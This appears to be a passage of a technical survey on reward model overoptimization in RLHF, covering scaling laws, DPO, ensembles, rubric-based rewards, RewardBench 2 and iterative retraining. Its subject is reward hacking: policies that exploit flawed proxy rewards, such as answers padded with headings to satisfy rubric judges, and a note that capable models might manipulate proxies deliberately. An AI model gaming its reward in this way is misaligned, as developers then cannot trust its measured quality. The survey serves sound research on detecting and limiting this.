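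The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gold reward at that peak is β · d. Because α/β is in the exponent, a small error in the fit can move the predicted peak a long way. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.3, the peak is at a KL divergence of 28 nats, but a β that is 10% higher puts it at 17. In the best-of-n example, the same change moves the peak only from 4 nats to 3.3. The reinforcement learning formula also fails near the start of training, where its slope tends to infinity as d approaches 0.

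Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted gold rewards up to n = 60,000. But the formula describes an average over many prompts, and results on a single prompt can differ. When asked what is full of holes but still holds water, one policy answered "A sponge" under best-of-10, with a gold score of 0.48. Under best-of-100 it gave an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Under best-of-30,000 it gave an answer about potholes, which scored higher than the sponge answer on both measures.

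### Why gold reward falls

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response whose proxy score is 2 points higher then has a gold reward 1 point higher on average, no matter how strongly the optimizer selects. The policy's average gold reward therefore rises less than its proxy score, but it doesn't fall.

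Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They expect labelling new responses between rounds of optimization to reduce this second kind of error but not the first.

For best-of-n, *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that gold reward depends on the proxy only through the average gold reward of the responses at each proxy rank. Rescaling the proxy's scores to improve its calibration therefore does nothing to prevent overoptimization if their order stays the same.

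Ranking accuracy can miss the problem too. Suppose a proxy ranks responses correctly, except that the 1% it places at the top are the worst. Only about 2% of random pairs include one of these responses, so the proxy's accuracy is still 98%. But best-of-16 returns one of them 15% of the time, best-of-100 63% of the time, and best-of-1,000 almost always.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were more robust. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all sizes, while β fell as the proxy grew, which makes the peak later and higher.

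More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance, which corresponds to a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, and four passes over them lowered it only to 0.684. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues found only weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss hold up equally well under optimization. If they always did, developers could use that loss as a certificate.

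Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion, so it gained less from optimization, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

By Lambert's estimate, reinforcement learning used about ten times as much KL divergence as best-of-n to produce the same pattern. A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. The two methods look more alike when compared at the same proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

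A KL penalty did not improve the best trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence. Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. This may be because KL divergence rises only slightly when a rare output becomes much more common, as the theory of density ratios shows. Gao and colleagues warn that their result on the KL penalty may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

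Weakening the KL penalty can improve gold performance. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested online DPO, which trains on comparisons of fresh responses, with penalty weights from 0.1 down to 0.002. Peak gold performance rose from 357 to 1,122 on the Elo scale, a rating based on wins and losses. The smoothed KL values at these peaks were only 0.06 and 0.89, so the policies may not have moved far enough to get worse, and the experiment doesn't establish a safe KL limit.

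### Methods without a separate reward model

DPO and related methods don't use a separate proxy reward model, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two alternatives, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. The gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

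With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after seeing 25% of the data and then got worse. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under IPO. Correcting for length, the best-known bias in preference data, did not eliminate overoptimization.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the form used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as their formula, so the data don't single out one formula.

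The log density ratios that these methods treat as rewards can also be tested for accuracy on preference pairs. Among models of the same size, this accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate, so a developer who picked the checkpoint with the best accuracy would have had little reason to expect it to write the best summaries.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to comparisons that don't determine a unique optimal policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference policy, and the data contain two comparisons of the first two responses, with opposite results. Any policy that makes the first two equally likely then minimizes DPO's loss. That includes a policy that gives each of them 50%, but also one that gives each of them 0.1% and the third response 99.8%, even though no comparison includes the third response.

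### Partial relief from ensembles

If several reward models make different mistakes, their disagreement can reveal which scores to distrust. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

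Suppose four models give a poor response a score of 2 and the fifth gives it −1, while all five give a good response 1. The poor response averages 1.4, so averaging ranks it above the good one. Taking the lowest score gives the poor response −1, and subtracting half the variance (1.44) from the average gives it 0.68. The good response still scores 1 under both of these cautious methods, so both rank it higher.

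The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. Coste and colleagues also ran experiments with 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement between human raters. Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, the two cautious methods showed no overoptimization with or without label noise, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. In the main experiments, which used proxies with 44 million parameters, ensembles raised final gold reward over single proxies by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

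Under PPO, the cautious methods alone reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without a notable loss of gold reward. With a single proxy, preventing overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. Taking the lowest score helps only if at least one member doesn't overrate the response. All five proxies started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, so they may well have shared errors. That limits how far these results extend to a proxy whose training data contain a systematic bias.

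### How many comparisons a KL budget needs

More comparisons should make it safe to optimize further. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much further. In their model, each possible response has an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response suitable with probability p. The developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K. The expected gain in gold reward over the base policy is then at most

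σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K follows because the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and minimizing this bound over t gives σ√(2K). The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt, and the data contain no information about responses that weren't compared. The best of m independent normal rewards is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so even a perfect choice among the compared responses can't gain more than this on average, with m about 2pM.

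Aouad and colleagues also prove that some set of comparisons achieves a gain of at least

c · σ · √min{K, log(p√(2M))}

for a positive constant c, as long as p√(2M) is at least 4. Their construction picks about √(2M) responses and compares every pair of them. The same two limits hold for noisy Bradley-Terry labels, except that c then depends on the amount of noise.

They conclude that K should grow in line with log(pM). With p = 0.1 and 10,000 comparisons, the upper limit stops rising at a budget of 7.6 nats, where it is 3.9σ. With a million comparisons, it stops at 12.2 nats and 4.9σ, so a hundred times as much data raises its maximum by only about 27%. Developers can't use these numbers as settings for a real training run, because p is a stylized quantity that they can't readily measure. The lower limit also stops rising much earlier, at 2.6 nats for 10,000 comparisons.

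The theorem assumes that the choice of comparisons does not depend on the rewards or on future prompts, and that the base policy does not depend on the rewards either. Because the rewards are independent, a label on one response gives no information about the reward of a similar one, whereas real reward models are useful because they generalize.

In this model, optimization beyond log(pM) also brings no further gain in gold reward but doesn't reduce it. The proxy in the proof is the expected gold reward given the data, so its average score equals the policy's average gold reward, and a larger K never does harm. The decline seen in experiments must therefore come from errors that such an ideal proxy doesn't have.

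Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each one reached with best-of-n, for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

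The evidence for the exact formula is weaker. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. That curve fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy, while √(log M) fitted better for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. The experiments show strongly diminishing returns from more data, but they test the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs. They also reweight or select responses from a fixed policy instead of training a new one.

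### Rubric rewards

Many developers now compute rewards from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. A language model judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In experiments with rubrics, this judge serves as the proxy, and a stronger judge supplies the gold reward. Unlike in the original design, the proxy is not trained on the gold model's labels.

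Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 medical prompts from a separate benchmark, where GPT-4o-mini gave the proxy score and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the gold score. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. The proxy reward on the training prompts averaged 98% late in the run, so it did not reveal the decline.

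The decline was much steeper in science. Gold reward peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell by 21.5 points, to about 46% at step 600. By then GPT-4o-mini accepted 89.5% of the criteria. It accepted 43.4% of all criteria against the gold judge's verdict, and rejected only 0.1% that the gold judge accepted. Late in training, the model's answers consisted largely of headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

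Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this with rubric dropout, which ignores a random part of each rubric at every training step. All responses to a prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then pays off only some of the time. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were:

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Peak gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Average proxy–gold gap |
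|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 points |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.7 points |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 points |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.9 points |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 points |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, gold reward still fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were dropped. Dropping near-duplicate criteria together helped further in most runs. If two criteria cover the same requirement, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes the requirement only 25% of the time, compared with 50% when they are dropped as a block.

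The medical gains may be partly chance, since Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once. They ran one medical setting twice, using a 4-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout. The late gold scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The difference between these two runs with the same settings was larger than the medical effect at 8 billion parameters. The science gains of 6 to 7 points at that size are more convincing.

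In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a judge's accuracy before training with its errors during training, using a panel of three frontier models for the gold reward. On the initial policy's responses, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. Among criteria the judge had only just begun to credit, the share rejected by all three panel members rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

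Before optimization, a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both subjects. With this judge, the share of new credits that were false stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The accurate judge thus kept its advantage under optimization, although its error rate among new credits was well above its initial 8% disagreement with the panel. Some of that difference is due to selection, because newly credited criteria are more likely to be doubtful.

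### Errors that the gold reward shares

This design works well for showing cause and timing, because researchers can change the proxy while keeping everything else the same and see at which step the two scores diverge. But it reveals only the errors that the gold reward doesn't share. Gao and colleagues note that reward models may be strongly correlated with each other, and that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. An error common to both models raises both scores, so it looks like an improvement. Splitting human preference data in half has the same weakness, because a bias common among the raters appears in both halves.

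Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even when the policy had trained with the stronger judge, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges assessing overall quality without the rubrics preferred the original one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including content, so the gold score couldn't measure much of this decline.

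A fall in the gold score is easier to trust than a rise. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in the gold judge would shift the whole curve without bending it downward. A judge whose bias changes with the policy's style could still produce a false decline, so they also checked the answers themselves. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adds known biases to the judge, which makes it possible to tell exactly when the policy starts to exploit them. Natural biases may be harder for both the policy and the researchers to find, though.

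Most of the models in these experiments are also small. The largest trained policy had 32 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues used it in a check that reproduced the rise in false credits with the weak judge. Gao and colleagues caution that their curves may not hold for models that, unlike theirs, are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

A curve fitted in one setting also does not give a safe stopping point for another. Yang and colleagues used the same model, training algorithm and pair of judges for medicine and science. Late in training, the average gold score was 3 points below its peak in medicine and 17 points below its peak in science.

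## Reward models tested on outputs they were not trained on

Optimizing a policy against each candidate reward model takes a lot of computation. In the experiments behind *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a single PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs, while testing an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the benchmark took about eight minutes. Developers therefore usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test set of responses from other models. That accuracy is useful to them only if it predicts how the reward model will perform on responses from the policy they train.

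### Early tests of accuracy as a predictor

LeVine and colleagues (2023) found in translation experiments that the reward model's calibration changed along with its accuracy. They did not optimize a policy, so their results do not show how much such changes matter for training.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of a policy optimized against it. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as the gold reward for the other nine, which acted as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and the share of the possible gold-reward gain that a policy achieved when optimized against the proxy. The rank correlation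 between these two measures, which is 1 if both put the reward models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Even so, reward models of similar accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality.

Wen and colleagues found that testing the reward model on responses from the model they went on to optimize did not reliably help. The correlation was 0.64 for best-of-n and 0.65 for PPO. The quality of the compared responses mattered more. Accuracy was most predictive for PPO when the test pairs compared a top-ranked response with a middling one, and for best-of-n when they compared a middling response with a poor one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further towards high-reward responses, so the reward model has to distinguish good responses from very good ones.

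Changing the test prompts weakened the correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance. Best-of-n results in mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.24 with accuracy on coding prompts. For PPO, the correlation fell steadily as the researchers rewrote more of the test prompts. Scoring more responses per prompt strengthened the correlation, even with the same annotation budget.

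These reward models differed only in how noisy their labels were, which favours accuracy as a predictor. Public reward models also differ in their underlying language model, training prompts and spread of scores.

### How RewardBench 2 works

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. About 70% of the prompts come from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, and Malik and colleagues checked them for overlap with twenty common evaluations of language models. In five areas, the reward model scores four responses to each prompt and gets credit only if it scores the one correct response highest, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

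The source of the labels varies by area. In factuality, a case was kept only if GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on which response was accurate, which removed about 30% of the cases. Programs checked whether responses followed precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. For questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, the reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the margin between the two groups should exceed the spread among the correct answers.

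The responses come from 20 language models and some human writers. This variety matters because reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. Malik and colleagues found this by comparing rankings of eight models' responses to 977 prompts. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench, and the best score at publication was 84.1%.

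### Good at selecting, poor at training

The benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model not yet trained on preferences, and had each of 113 reward models pick one. The average quality of the picks on seven test suites correlated at 0.87 with the benchmark score. They chose a weak generator because stronger models gave mostly correct responses, which left the reward models little to choose between. Best-of-16 makes no response more than 16 times as likely as before, so this result covers only a modest shift from the original model.

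They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data reached 60.3. The table lists the reward models by benchmark score. "Tulu" and "Skywork" in the second column are collections of preference data, and the PPO prompts came from the Tulu collection.

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
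|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | Both | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Both | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 8B | Both | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B | Both | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 8B | Both | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| Tulu 8B | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
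| Tulu 8B | Tulu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| Tulu 8B | Tulu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| Tulu 8B | Tulu | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tulu 8B | Tulu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B | Tulu, flipped labels | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 8B | Tulu, flipped labels | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 8B | Tulu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The benchmark identified the reward models that Malik and colleagues had deliberately spoiled. Among the nine sound reward models that matched the policy in lineage and prompts, benchmark scores did not predict how well the trained policies performed. The reward models scored between 49.8 and 68.5, but the policies trained against them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The three highest-scoring reward models, built on Llama Instruct, barely improved the policy, although the Llama and Tulu models descend from the same pretrained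 model. The two reward models trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO runs, also lagged, by about 2 points on average.

The Llama-based reward models were also the best of the 17 at picking among 16 responses from the model that PPO started with, so the problem appeared only in training. Late overoptimization cannot fully explain it, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run. They also repeated the mismatched models' runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. But they did not measure the reward models' accuracy on the trained policies' responses. The cause could therefore be errors on new outputs or, as in the experiments of Razin and colleagues, scores that give the learning algorithm a weak signal.

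Other benchmarks had the same weakness. On the original RewardBench, each of the five mismatched reward models scored higher than all nine sound, matched ones. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model.

### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

Even reward models with nearly identical scores on several benchmarks can have opposite effects on a policy's performance. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. In pairwise comparisons from RewardBench 2, Qwen3-14B was right 87.9% of the time and RRM-32B 88.5%, and on two other benchmarks they were within a point of each other. Lai and colleagues then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs,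 but the policy's performance on outside tests improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

The judges differed in how often they reached correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. If someone describes a presentation that went terribly, for example, a judge may correctly prefer the sympathetic reply but justify the choice by its bullet points. Training against this judge would reward bullet points. Gemini 3 Pro compared each judge's reasons with reference reasons and found a mismatch in 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts on RewardBench 2 and 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's.

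Training a judge on verdicts alone can make mismatched reasons more common. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by only 0.2 points, to 88.1%, while the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons rose to 29.0%. When Lai and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts with matching reasons, accuracy reached 92.0% and the share fell to 14.6%. Policies trained with these judges also did better. However, the comparison of RRM-32B with Qwen3-14B covers only one pair of models, and a judge's written reasons may not determine its verdict. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons.

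### Errors that harm training and errors that help

Ranking accuracy counts every mistake equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, April 2026), the effect of a mistake depends on the initial policy and the learning algorithm. The paper analyses policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, in a simplified setting with one prompt, a fixed list of responses and exact gradients. Each response y has a logit, a number that the model converts into a probability. If the responses share no features, the logit changes at the rate

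π(y) · (r(y) − average reward of the current policy)

A response's logit therefore rises only if its score is above the policy's average, and it rises faster if the response is already common.

In one of the paper's examples, the best response has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%. Three bad responses each have a reward of −1 and share the remaining 45%. The average reward is 0, so under the true reward the mediocre response's logit rises at a rate of 0.4 and the best response's at 0.05. The policy first concentrates on the mediocre response and then stalls there. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average falls to −0.9, the mediocre response's logit starts to fall, and the best response's rises at 0.095. The policy then reaches the best response sooner, and Shang and colleagues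 prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough.

A reward model error is harmful if it scores a poor response above the best one, because the policy may then converge on the poor response. It can also be harmful when the poor response scores below the best one but above the policy's average, because the policy can stall on the poor response if it is common at the start. A wrong score below the policy's initial average is usually harmless, unless it belongs to the best response. Wrong scores for responses that the initial policy almost never gives are also harmless.

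This last result covers a limited amount of training, so it is consistent with the earlier worked example, in which optimization raised the probability of a flawed response from 0.1% to 89%. That example describes the ideal end point of KL-penalized optimization. The starting probability below which an error is guaranteed to be harmless shrinks exponentially as training continues, so a rare error may be harmless in a short run but not in a long one. If the response features have length 1, each additional unit of training time divides this threshold by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

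Shang and colleagues also observed stalling in a real model. They asked Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, such as opening with a verb and starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. When one constraint was much easier at first and each earned half the reward, the model could learn only the easier one. Rewarding the model only when it satisfied both constraints taught it both in about half the runs and neither in the rest.

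### Accuracy on the training prompts

To apply the theory, Shang and colleagues proposed a harm-aware accuracy. It ignores a ranking mistake if the reward model scores all the worse responses below the policy's average, since such responses don't gain probability. They trained four small language models on prompts from UltraFeedback with each of 13 public reward models, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They then compared each reward model's accuracy with the increase in gold reward. Their published results imply the following rank correlations:

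| Policy | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Accuracy on training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | −0.24 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | −0.40 | −0.11 | 0.4 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | −0.89 | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Reward model accuracy on the training prompts was a better predictor than accuracy on RewardBench 2 for all four policies. A reward model influences a policy only through its scores on the prompts used in training, so its mistakes on other prompts may not affect the policy. ArmoRM labelled both tests, so a difference in labelling standards cannot explain the result. But the tests differed in their responses as well as their prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompts.

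None of the accuracy measures was a good predictor. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation must have a magnitude of at least about 0.56 to be statistically significant, and only the −0.89 for OLMo does. Reward models that scored higher on RewardBench 2 tended to give worse results when used to train OLMo.

The same reward model can be the best choice for one policy and do great harm to another, and an accuracy score that doesn't depend on the policy cannot predict both outcomes. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward ranked 82.8% of the pairs on the training prompts correctly. It produced the largest gain for OLMo of the 13 reward models, 0.28, but lowered the gold reward of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model by 1.9. A GPT-4 judge preferred the Llama model's new responses to its original ones in only 0.9% of cases.

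### A judge that stayed calibrated

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (November 2026) is the clearest case of a checked property that still held after optimization. Its judge is a language model with 26 billion parameters and an added output layer that gives the probability that an answer is correct. The judge evaluates the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders and averages the results, because language models tend to favour an option based on its position. A formula with two parameters then adjusts the probability. The researchers fitted these parameters to 1,024 labelled mathematics answers from four other models and kept them fixed while training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO.

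The comparison judge used the same underlying model, prompt and calibration data, but took its probability from the model's ordinary next-word predictions. An answer key, which neither judge had access to, was used to determine whether each of the 25,600 answers in each run was correct.

| Measured on the changing policy's own answers | Calibrated judge | Comparison judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
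| Mean squared error of the probability | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Average reward minus true accuracy, over training | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

The policy also improved, from 72.2% to 76.8% accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 held-out problems. It reached 76.9% when the answer key supplied the reward, but only 72.8% with random rewards, so most of the gain came from the information in the reward. Answers grew longer, which can be a sign that a policy is exploiting its judge, but they grew just as much with the answer key.

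Better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. Training with the comparison judge gave 75.5%, and the 1.3-point difference is within the margin of error. In 57% of the groups of answers that GRPO compared, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so neither judge could provide much useful signal there.

The runs lasted only 100 steps, with one policy, one subject and one run per reward. The judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, and a stronger policy might find errors in the judge that this one could not. The researchers work for FuturixAI, the company that built the judge.

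The calibration fitted to mathematics was less accurate on other models' answers in other subjects. The calibration error was 0.088 for graduate-level science questions and 0.142 for code. When the judge's initial probability that a piece of code was correct exceeded 90%, the code was correct only 74% of the time. Refitting the two parameters on 100 labelled coding answers lowered the error for code to 0.090.

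Calibration also failed on hard mathematics problems. A separate 50-step run used only the 1,758 training problems that the initial policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. On average, the judge gave answers a 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct. It still ranked them fairly well, with an 89% chance that a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one.

A change in the share of correct answers can cause this kind of overconfidence even if the judge still tells right from wrong as well as before. In the calibration data, 36% of the answers were correct. By Bayes' rule, evidence that justifies a probability of 50% there justifies only about 27% where 17% of answers are correct. The same effect may explain why the judge was slightly underconfident on the full training set, where the policy solved most problems in at least half of its attempts. A fitted calibration,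 like a conformal margin, depends on the mix of cases used to fit it, and here the choice of prompts changed that mix. The paper proposes refitting the calibration on about a hundred labelled hard answers but has not yet tested this.

### Distance and disagreement as warning signs

Checks against an answer key or human labels are not always practical during training, so researchers have looked for warning signs that need no labels. LeVine and colleagues adapted a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs in classification so that it flags prompts and responses unlike the reward model's training data. Treating these flags as warnings assumes that a reward model is more reliable on responses closer to that data.

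*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, June 2026) casts doubt on this assumption. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO at three strengths of the KL penalty, then optimized each version against three reward models trained on resampled data. They measured how far a response's internal representation in one of the reward models was from the average representation of the training data, and how much the three reward models' scores disagreed. From the weakest penalty to the strongest, the distance fell from about 0.175 to 0.163, while the disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.09. The policy with the strongest penalty would therefore look safest by distance but riskiest by disagreement.

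Distance from the average of the training data can mislead because there may be no data near the average. If half of the training responses are very short and half are very long, a medium-length response is close to the average but unlike any of them. Measuring distance to the nearest training examples would avoid this problem, but it still would not show whether the reward model had learned the right criteria from those examples.

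Sahoo and colleagues tested only three settings in one model family, so their evidence is thin. They measured distance before the final optimization and disagreement during it, so the two figures may describe different responses. They also attribute the disagreement to responses far from the training data, which contradicts their own measurements. They conclude that stronger penalties lead to more reward hacking, but by their definition the proxy reward grew less than the true reward for most of training.

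Disagreement among reward models also fails to reveal errors that they all share. A warning from either signal is a good reason to label some of the policy's new responses, but the absence of a warning does not show that the reward model is reliable.

Developers can also examine what a reward model favours in the current policy's own responses. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes a procedure for developers who want to replace one reward model with another. They sample about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts and score them with both models. For each behaviour of interest, such as response length, they calculate its covariance with the change in score among responses to the same prompt. A positive covariance predicts that the new reward model will encourage more of that behaviour. The same calculation with a stronger judge's quality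 ratings predicts whether quality will rise or fall.

The exact solution for KL-penalized training shows why this works for small changes. If the reward changes by a small amount Δr, the average of a behaviour f under the optimal policy changes by approximately Cov(f, Δr)/β, where the covariance is over that policy's responses before the change. As the policy changes during training, the covariance can grow, shrink or change sign, so the paper recommends tracking the KL divergence and repeating the measurement on fresh responses at later checkpoints.

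## Experiments that retrain the reward model on the new outputs

No theorem guarantees that repeatedly labelling new responses and retraining a neural reward model will converge, so the evidence has to come from experiments. In the most detailed experiment, retraining removed much of the overoptimization, but in a smaller one the retrained reward model led the policy away from the best response.

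### Four rounds of labelling and retraining

Wolf and colleagues ran the loop four times, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human annotators. In each round, the current policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. They trained a 70-million-parameter proxy on these choices, then optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against it with 6,000 steps of PPO. Every 300 steps, both reward models scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

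The KL penalty was so weak that some policies drifted more than 200 nats from the reference policy. At that distance, the average gold reward was negative in the first round but stayed positive by the fourth, as long as each round restarted training from the reference policy.

The size of the improvement depended on which comparisons the reward model learned from. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the latest 1,000 comparisons, or a sample of constant size drawn equally from all rounds, also prevented the collapse but gave lower gold rewards. The sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone.

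These results help separate the effects of fresh responses and more data. A reward model trained on only the latest comparisons had no more data than the first one, yet it held up much better, so the source of the responses matters. Pooling probably helped further because it added data, since the pooled set reached 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round and mixing old and new data at constant size helped little. A useful control would label 4,000 pairs of the reference policy's responses at the start and train once. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so part of the gain may come from passing a similar threshold.

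The next round of optimization can still move beyond the newly labelled responses. To track this, Wolf and colleagues rescaled the proxy and gold scores to the same mean and variance and measured how much their distributions differed. In every round the difference grew again at high KL divergence, fastest in the first round. The average scores alone did not show this mismatch. Even a small difference would not guarantee that the proxy and gold models agree, because two reward models can have the same distribution of scores but rank the responses in opposite orders.

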